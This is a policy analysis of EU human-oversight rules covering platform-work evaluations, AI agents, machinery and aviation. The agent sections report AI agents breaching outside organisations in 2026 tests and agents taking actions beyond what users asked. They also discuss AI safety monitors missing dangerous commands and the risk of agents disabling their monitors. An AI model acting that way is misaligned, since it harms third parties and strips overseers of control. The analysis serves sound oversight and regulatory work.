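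Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the start of December. Eurofound (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, asked the government in September to present one. Until these countries act, workers there mostly have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or existing national law.

The directive sets minimum standards, so a country can require an evaluation every year or every six months, and can allow more specific rules through collective agreements. Neither Haász nor Simet and Bacciarelli mention a country that has chosen a shorter interval. A company that works across the EU could eventually face different intervals in different countries. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from an employment law firm, Parekh and Bell emphasise that it is uncertain how countries will implement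 the rules. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

### Is two years too long?

A platform that updates its software every week releases about 100 versions in two years. If a fault can begin at any time and only the evaluation can find it, the fault lasts a year on average and two years at worst. With an evaluation every six months, the average would fall to three months.

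In 2020 a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work by reducing their access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. Such harm could continue unnoticed between reviews because, as with discrimination in lending, the pattern is visible only across many people. After two years, many of the affected riders may have left.

More frequent evaluation does not always reveal more problems. A platform that has 1,000 couriers and closes 3% of their accounts each year would close only seven or eight per quarter, too few to distinguish any but the most extreme discrimination from chance. A platform with 100,000 couriers would close 750 per quarter at the same rate. Decisions about pay and job allocation are so numerous that even the smaller platform could check them every month. It might therefore make more sense to base the interval on the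 number of decisions, with two years as the maximum.

The directive requires evaluations "regularly and in any event every two years", which leaves room for more frequent ones. A large platform that always waited the full two years would struggle to explain why that was regular enough for software it changed every week. Platforms must also "oversee" the effects of their systems between evaluations, but the directive sets no frequency for this oversight, which makes it hard to prove that a platform has done too little.

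Several events require a platform to act sooner:

- Before it makes changes that affect working conditions, it must inform workers and their representatives.
- Before it decides on a substantial change to how it uses an automated system, it must consult the representatives. They can bring in an expert, whose reasonable costs a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay.
- If its oversight finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent similar decisions, and may have to modify or stop using the system.
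- If a review shows that a decision infringed a worker's rights, it must also prevent similar decisions in future.

None of these expressly requires a new evaluation. The consultation takes place before a change, when nobody has yet seen its effects on couriers. A short check would also be useful a few weeks after any update that affects pay, job allocation or suspensions. A sudden rise in requests for review could trigger one too.

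Event-based reviews also have a weakness, because the platform is usually the first to judge whether a change is "substantial". It could make 50 small adjustments to how it allocates jobs without consulting anyone, even though together they may amount to a major change. ESMA warns of the same risk with trading algorithms. A fixed date helps because the review happens whether or not anyone notices the change or admits that it matters.

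Cost is the main argument against a shorter interval. Four evaluations in two years would cost more than one, though probably less than four times as much once the platform had set up the data and methods. Under the directive, governments are also to avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies. But platforms must already update some figures, such as the number of people working through them, every six months, or every year for small companies if national law allows it. These figures are easier to produce than an evaluation, but a platform that reports them twice a year could, at little extra cost, also report how many suspensions it made and how many it reversed.

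There appears to be no published comparison of review intervals. The public dispute between platforms and workers has focused more on whether people take part in individual decisions. Uber maintains that its policies already include human review and a way to contest suspensions. Worker Info Exchange, a group that supported the drivers in Amsterdam, wants people involved in more decisions. The group's international foundation argues that setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement breaches the GDPR, in a collective claim against Uber published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. If the claim succeeds, evaluating pay and allocation decisions every two years would not be enough, and Uber would have to involve people in them or find a legal exception. Nobody could thoughtfully approve every fare, so in practice people might set the pricing rules and review contested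 cases.

Some evaluations may take place without workers' representatives. The directive gives a right to take part only to representatives of people who have, or should have, an employment contract. Representatives of self-employed people can receive information about the evaluation but have no right to help carry it out. A platform whose couriers are all genuinely self-employed could therefore choose its own questions and methods, and the couriers' representatives would see only the results.

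The European Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029. Even in the four countries that were on time, a platform that waits the full two years will have completed only one evaluation by then.

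## AI agents: approving each action or supervising the whole task

A delivery platform's software suspends one account at a time, so a person can check each suspension separately. An AI agent works through a chain of actions in which each step depends on the last. If a company asks an agent to pay its outstanding invoices, the agent may search the mailbox, open 40 attachments, look up bank details, make the payments and archive the messages. A person could approve every step, approve only the payments, watch the agent and interrupt it if necessary, or read the log afterwards.

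EU law largely leaves open whether a person must approve each of an AI agent's actions or supervise the task as a whole. The evidence suggests that people who receive many approval requests accept nearly all of them, including dangerous ones. It is probably better to ask them less often, about the actions that matter most.

### Why agents are hard to oversee

Conventional software mostly follows paths that programmers wrote in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) explain in *Agent-Native Applications* that an agent built on a large language model chooses its actions as it works, including some that nobody anticipated. Tests before deployment can cover only part of what it might do.

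Agents can also work for a long time. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a coding task that ran for 25 hours. If an agent acted every 20 seconds for that long, it would take 4,500 actions. A person who spent ten seconds approving each action would need 12.5 hours, and the agent would have to wait every time.

Checking the finished work is not enough either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that a coding agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers. Checking each step separately can also mislead a reviewer. *Article 14 at runtime* gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action may be routine, but in that order they can look like data theft.

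### When an agent is high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission's draft guidelines classify them by intended purpose, like any other system. An agent sold for shortlisting job applicants will have to meet Article 14 from December 2027, but one sold for writing software or paying invoices generally will not, even though its mistakes could be very expensive.

Many agents are general assistants with no such specific purpose. If a company turns one into a tool for selecting applicants, Article 25 of the Act treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system. The company then has to design the system for human oversight as well as carry out that oversight.

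Most of the data on how people oversee agents come from software development, which is largely outside the high-risk rules. They provide evidence of how people behave, but little evidence of whether anyone complies with Article 14.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

| | What the person does | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or refuses every step | Stopping a single bad step | Too many requests |
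| Approval of risky actions | Decides only on steps such as payments and deletions | Preventing the worst harm | Someone or something must first sort the actions correctly |
| Live monitoring | Follows the work and interrupts when necessary | Noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task | Attention fades, and a fast action may finish first |
| Review of logs | Reads the record afterwards | Finding patterns across many tasks | Too late for the action itself |

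In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is in the loop under the first two arrangements and on the loop when monitoring live. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. For example, a very capable agent can still be required to get a person's approval before every payment.

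Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners combine the arrangements by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens and reviewing it later. How closely they check an action depends on both its consequences and how much time they have. A deletion can do just as much harm when time is short, so it makes sense to set some checkpoints before the work starts.

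### What people do in practice

The largest published dataset comes from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

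The conclusion is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been watching closely or not watching at all. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

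People were less involved in complex work. Among customers who built their own products on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong.

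An independent survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring. While 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Among developers who carefully read the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

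Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Developers of systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also laxer than others about six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and developers described their own behaviour, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Companies should not expect overseers to become more careful merely because they have been told about past incidents.

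### Do people stop dangerous actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Finding out would require checking how often they approve requests known to be mistaken. The same is true of the Spanish police officers who followed 95% of a system's recommendations.

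In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses AI to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have stopped almost no additional commands (943 instead of 937).

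Anthropic sells this product, so it had a reason to welcome the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so a developer protecting a real customer database would probably do better. But the testers' performance declined after many requests, and it is hard to see why real work would prevent that.

A second experiment produced better results for human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second relied on an AI model to review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading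 private information.

Asking users to approve each action blocked about six percentage points more of the unwanted actions than AI review did, but the gap could easily be due to chance. People probably did relatively well here because eighteen requests leave little time for fatigue and because users are well placed to judge whether an action goes beyond what they wanted. A shell command is much harder for most people to judge.

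The standing rules did worst, with the share of unwanted actions blocked 20 percentage points lower than under approval of each action. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. A rule that the agent must ask before spending money therefore gives little protection if the user approves the payment.

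### Asking about fewer actions

If repeated requests wear people down, one remedy is to ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 25-hour task would produce 36 requests instead of 4,500, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need 72 minutes. The share of irreversible actions would be much higher for an agent that mainly makes payments.

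Sorting the actions is difficult. Software might class reading a file of passwords as reversible because it changes nothing, but nobody can make the passwords secret again once the agent has sent them to someone. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. These are better triggers than irreversibility alone.

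People may also be better at judging plans than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of these rejections are surely about quality or taste, but they show that people read the plans. An accountant could approve a list of 40 payments before the agent starts, and the agent would then have to ask only before departing from the list.

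A request also has to show the consequences of approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A user would find it much easier to refuse a request to "delete 214 customer files that have no backup" than a request to run a script called "setup", which doesn't show what the script will do.

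Another way to reduce requests is to confine the agent to a closed environment, or sandbox, where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut requests by 84%. Sandboxing works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly, so part of the overseer's work comes before the task begins.

### Must there be evidence for every action?

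*Article 14 at runtime* argues that companies need to record a decision for every consequential action an agent attempts. Software would permit the action, refuse it or send it to a person, and would record the reason in a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to people. This is a good answer because it distinguishes collecting evidence about each action from having a person approve it. Article 14 does not clearly require either, but only collecting evidence is feasible for a 25-hour task.

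Wehrung's other, stronger objection is that a company should ask why an agent had permission to read, export and delete data before asking what it did with those permissions. If an invoice agent has no permission to delete data, the company doesn't need a person to approve deletions.

Even a complete log may not show that anyone oversaw the agent. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Thokozile Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician had seen and whether intervention had been possible. For an agent, a useful record would include the request as it appeared on screen, how long the person looked at it, and whether the person could still stop the action.

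### Systems with many agents

Even good logs and well-chosen requests may not be enough when several agents work together. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework mainly concerns real-time oversight, concede that such oversight "may be infeasible" for these systems, whose agents can affect each other in ways that are hard to interpret. They suggest that these systems may also need guardrails in place before deployment.

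Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a design of this kind. A specification lists what the agents may do, software blocks everything else, and the work pauses at set points for a person's decision. Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms but does not test how well people decide at those points.

Article 14 contains no exemption for systems that are too complicated to follow, but a person can check a result before it takes effect without following every exchange between the agents. For example, ten recruitment agents could work unobserved in a closed environment, with a recruiter overseeing the outcome in real time by reviewing the application before any rejection leaves that environment. The recruiter would need the original application as well as the agents' summary, or a mistake by the first agent could pass through all the others unnoticed.

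### Can another AI system do the overseeing?

For many users, AI already checks an agent's individual actions. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. The check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

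Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, so an AI monitor can help the human overseer but cannot replace them. Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight allows for technological support, and trading firms already depend on automatic alerts. A monitor supports human oversight only if it alerts a competent person to problems in time for them to act. If it allows and blocks actions by itself and nobody ever examines its decisions, it is an automatic limit, like a hard block on a trading order, rather than a form of human oversight, though it may well protect people better than a tired reviewer would.

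In the forum discussion, Wehrung expects AI agents to do much of the compliance documentation because people could not keep up. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such an agent can verify that a review took place, but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them.

Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research tried the check against attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and after improvements it still missed 7% of them. Someone should therefore examine a sample of the actions the monitor allowed, just as a hospital should audit the X-rays its software cleared. If the same company built the agent and the monitor, both may also overlook the same problems.

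A monitor is also of little use if the agent can switch it off. The agent should therefore not be able to change the system that monitors it, and a person should receive an alert if the monitoring stops.

### The 2026 incidents and the Commission's response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission asked both companies for information in October.

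Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true, even well-trained overseers who rely on AI monitors will have less information.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a Dublin summit that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. But the Commission is enforcing the Act's separate rules for developers of powerful general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce the risks, rather than relying on Article 14. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to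 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

These rules may not cover the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models were being tested at the time. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The Commission says it is assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

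The EU's advisers want stricter oversight for some agents than for others. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors, recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while lower-risk uses could move faster. Because the advice lists autonomy and reversibility as well as high risk, it would cover some agents that the Act's high-risk rules do not. For example, an agent that pays invoices without asking would need closer oversight than one that drafts the payments for an accountant to send, although neither is on the Act's high-risk list.

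## Machinery and aviation: moving AI rules into sector law

Article 14 of the AI Act will apply directly to software that reads brain scans but not to a warehouse robot, although an AI failure in either could injure someone. Since July 2026, any AI-specific requirement for people to oversee the robot has to come from machinery law, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add one. In aviation, such requirements already have to come from aviation law.

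### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws under which AI can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Its two sections have very different effects.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Cars, trains, civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery |
| Does Article 14 apply directly? | Yes, from August 2028 | No |
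| Must deployers monitor the system under Article 26? | Yes, from August 2028 | No |
| Where do oversight requirements come from? | The Act and the product law together | Sector law only |

For Section A products, the Act adds its requirements to those of the product law, and a manufacturer normally shows compliance with both in one assessment. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly everything in the Act except the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a new article on testing, and the articles that amend the sector laws. The oversight requirements then have to be written into each of those sector laws.

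### Who can write sector rules

| Who | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament and Council | A regulation or directive | A person must decide to suspend a platform worker's account |
| National parliaments | National law, where EU law leaves room | Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles |
| European Commission | A delegated or implementing act | Alerts within five seconds in algorithmic trading |
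| EU agencies | Technical specifications and guidance | ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading |
| Standards bodies | A harmonised standard, which companies may choose to follow | The draft European standard on human oversight |

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rarely write numbers into a law and usually leave details to the Commission. A delegated act lets the Commission supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts, and Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting in time. The five-second limit for trading alerts came from a delegated act, so these acts can set very precise timing for oversight, though they don't have to.

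### How machinery moved to Section B

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers thought that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", and they wanted simpler rules for a sector with its own technical problems.

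The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendments, concludes that they moved the protection without removing it. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, is more cautious, noting that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

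The caution seems justified, for three reasons.

First, the delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, which sets deployers' duties. A factory that uses an AI-controlled robot will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers. Workplace safety law does make employers responsible for safe equipment and training, so the factory is not free to leave the robot unattended, but those general duties were not written to address automation bias.

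The second problem is that the Act would not fill the gap if the Commission is late, because it has already stopped applying to machinery, apart from the few provisions that cover Section B. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the delegated act by early April 2028, and even that would leave manufacturers no time to redesign their machines.

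Finally, the acts could copy Article 14 almost word for word. That would satisfy the duty to "reflect" it, but a robot maker would still not know how many machines one person may supervise.

The amendments also narrow the range of AI that counts as a safety component. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a system used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that finds a robot's shortest route between shelves may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but it is a safety component if an error could send the robot down an aisle full of people. The manufacturer has to work out whether a failure would be dangerous before it knows whether it needs AI-specific oversight.

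### What machinery law already requires

The Machinery Regulation has its own rule on human supervision, which does not depend on the delegated acts or on whether the machine uses AI. It applies from 20 January 2027, so for about a year and a half it will be the main EU rule on supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as self-driving forklifts or weeding robots.

In the EUR-Lex version of the regulation, a machine of this kind performs its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Where relevant, it must have a "supervisory function", defined as remote, "non permanent" surveillance. The supervisor receives information and alerts but can only order the machine to start, stop, or move to a safe position and a safe state, and cannot drive it.

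The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them to present or impending dangers that require them to intervene. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is on the loop while the machine works, and in the loop if the machine needs their order to start.

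This resembles the German rules for driverless shuttles and has the same weakness, which is that the machine may fail to recognise a danger. Machinery law therefore relies first on physical protection. An autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, and must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when carrying out the supervisor's order. If a supervisor restarts a forklift without noticing a colleague behind it, the forklift should still avoid hitting the colleague.

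Under the rule, the supervisor's orders, including the order to stop, may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. This makes sense for orders to start or move the machine. Read literally, however, the rule also disables the remote stop when the camera or obstacle sensor fails, which is when a supervisor would most want to use it. The drafters may have assumed that a machine with a failed sensor stops on its own. The delegated acts would be a good place to state that a stop order must always work.

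The requirement for an active connection also has a drawback. A weeding robot in a valley with poor reception would have to stop whenever it lost the supervisor's signal, even in a fenced field with nobody in it. Bitkom made a similar objection to the German rules for vehicles. The objection is weaker for field robots, because a robot that stops in a field blocks nobody, whereas a shuttle may stop in a tunnel.

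The regulation sets no reaction time, no maximum number of machines per supervisor and no test of the supervisor's competence. The instructions for use must describe the machine's working areas and danger zones, but the special rule for autonomous machines does not require them to state how often someone should check the machine.

### Limiting the Act for products that stay in Section A

Eleven product laws, including those on medical devices, remain in Section A. Regulation 2026/1744 takes a more careful approach to these. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements of the AI Act if the product law contains a requirement that gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

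Suppose a law on lifts already required that a person be able to stop an AI-controlled lift safely and talk to the passengers. The Commission could then decide that the manufacturer need not also prove compliance with the Act's rule on stopping the system. The Commission could not drop the rest of Article 14 on that basis, because a stop button doesn't help anyone interpret the system's output.

The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that by another three, so the rules might become final only six months before the duties for these products start in August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, the Act's requirements apply in full. A delay would therefore deny manufacturers of lifts and medical devices some simplification, while a delay for machinery could leave workers without the new requirements.

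Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A hospital would still have to monitor its AI even if the manufacturer no longer had to follow every part of Article 14.

By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements into companies' existing procedures. A manufacturer could, for example, add the risk of automation bias to the risk assessment it already carries out under product law.

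### Aviation: levels of AI and the human role

The duty to carry over the Act's technical requirements is looser for aviation than for machinery. For machinery, the Commission must ensure that the requirements "are reflected". When it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must ensure only that they are "taken into account", so it can consider a requirement and still decide that it doesn't suit aircraft. The July 2026 regulation added the aviation duty to seven articles of the EU's aviation safety law, in what its recitals call a technical correction.

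The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares the technical rules. In a March 2024 concept paper, it sorted AI by how authority is divided between the system and its "end user", such as a pilot or air traffic controller. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Decide everything | Predicting how a situation will develop |
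| 1B | Helps choose between options | Decide everything | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically under direction | Check every decision and override every action | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself | Intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Override selected decisions when an alert shows that safety requires it | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
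| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing, because nobody is involved | Fully autonomous operation |

A later version adds a level 0 for systems that process information in the background without direct contact with a user.

The levels are more specific about the frequency of oversight than Article 14 is. At levels 2A and 2B, the person must be able to monitor the system actively, which in practice means following it while it works. At level 3A, they can wait for an alert. A drone company that wants to replace ten pilots with one supervisor can therefore tell that it is moving from level 2 to level 3 and needs reliable alerts to replace the pilots' attention.

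However, the levels do not always show what happens if the person does nothing. Level 2A includes both an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot aborts it and software that configures the aircraft for the approach after the pilot has decided on it. If the pilot fell asleep, the first system would land the aircraft, but the second would wait. The older scale of automation puts these two cases on separate levels. An aviation rule based on EASA's levels would also need to specify whether the system proceeds or waits when the pilot does nothing.

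A system also keeps the same level throughout its life, based on the most it can do. A drone that normally waits for orders but can complete a delivery with no one involved belongs to level 3B. This prevents a manufacturer from describing only the harmless mode. Because the level does not change when the pilot takes over, the manufacturer still has to explain separately who does what in each phase of flight.

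EASA's 2024 paper covered only levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. EASA also said it would not initially accept AI components in the functions where reliability matters most, evidently even if a pilot could override the system. This is a stricter starting point than in medicine, where an insulin pump may already adjust doses while the patient sleeps.

### Recent proposals and the move to level 3

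On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These specifications are general, and a second proposal is meant to apply them to individual fields of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. That proposal was not in the list of recent work that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September. The work is extensive because EASA's terms of reference for it list rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone traffic, aerodromes and ground handling.

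In June 2026 the agency also published a new draft of its concept paper, which covers level 3 for the first time. According to EASA (2026), level 3 could allow operations in which the human end user is remote or absent. Stakeholders had until 12 August to comment.

It is hard to see how anyone could oversee a level 3B system. mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post about the draft, describes two approaches. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In "delegated oversight", an independent technical system imitates a watchful human. The post says both are designed to satisfy Article 14.

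Remote oversight may well satisfy Article 14 if the alerts work. Delegated oversight is much harder to reconcile with the article, because a second machine cannot replace the human overseer, just as an AI monitor cannot replace the human overseer of an agent. When a drone is about to hit a building, delegated oversight is probably still better than relying on a person with half a second to react, but people would have to be able to examine the second machine's decisions and ground the fleet. Because aviation law only has to take Article 14 into account, EASA could perhaps adopt delegated oversight anyway, which would show how far a sector can depart from the general rule.

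EASA's conference paper warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and proposes that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" It also suggests that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. EASA's approach depends heavily on the verification being independent. The radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion before judging a mammogram were also checking the output, but seeing it first made their check less independent.

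### An example from air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template, which has real-time, systemic and compliance layers, to air traffic control, among other cases. If a tool predicts that two aircraft will come too close in six minutes and suggests that one of them turn, it is level 1B in EASA's scheme, because the controller decides.

The controller works in the real-time layer. Six minutes is much longer than a trader or driver has, but the controller is also handling other aircraft and may spend only a few seconds on this suggestion. They can reject it and give a different instruction.

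In the systemic layer, safety staff could compare several weeks of suggestions with what controllers did. If controllers rejected twice as many suggestions during thunderstorms, the staff might restrict the tool to good weather until the developer had improved it. EASA's concept paper would support this work, since it calls for a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and incidents. In the compliance layer, someone would check that the organisation keeps to the conditions of its approval, including any weather limit.

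When the tool is switched off, the aircraft keep flying and the controller has to manage them without help. If the organisation has used the tool to raise each controller's load from 15 aircraft to 20, a failure leaves the controller with five more than one person would normally manage alone. A useful rule for this field would therefore limit traffic to what controllers can handle during a failure, or require a plan for reducing it quickly. Article 14 refers to a "safe state" but does not mention either measure, and a standard written for all AI systems probably would not either.

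### Standards on human oversight

Standards are meant to turn general requirements into something an engineer can follow. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had not published their standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. The international bodies ISO and IEC are working on separate guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105. A company can use such guidance to organise its work, but an international standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless it also becomes a harmonised European standard.

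Some product laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, it can use this option for high-risk AI only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission instead, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. If the human oversight standard were still missing in 2028 and no common specification replaced it, the manufacturer would need an outside assessment even if every other standard were ready.

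The same general standard on oversight could determine how people supervise robots, even though machinery has left the general regime. Until there are harmonised standards or common specifications for AI under machinery law, a manufacturer that follows those adopted under the AI Act is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements on AI. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no such standards existed for machinery yet.

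The regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together. These standards may be the more promising way to set time limits, because one for mobile robots could specify how quickly an alert must reach the supervisor. A standard that has to suit lifts, toys and credit scores can hardly specify a number of seconds.

### Checklists or tests with people

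Even with a finished standard, someone has to decide how to prove that oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two methods, both unsatisfactory. Checklists are simple and take few resources, but a company can complete one even if its overseers are ineffective. Empirical tests measure whether people catch errors, but they take a lot of resources and their results depend on the context.

A checklist for a warehouse robot might cover whether the robot has a remote stop, whether its alerts are audible and whether the supervisor has completed a course. A site could pass all three checks even if its one supervisor receives 200 alerts per shift and ignores most of them. In an empirical test, supervisors would work a full shift at the real screens while testers staged some hazards without warning and counted how many the supervisors stopped in time.

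Such a test quickly becomes expensive, because showing a low miss rate takes many staged hazards. If supervisors stopped the robot in 30 out of 30 hazards, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1%, the company would need about 300 hazards without a single miss. The result would hold only for similar staff, workloads and software, so doubling the number of robots per supervisor could invalidate it.

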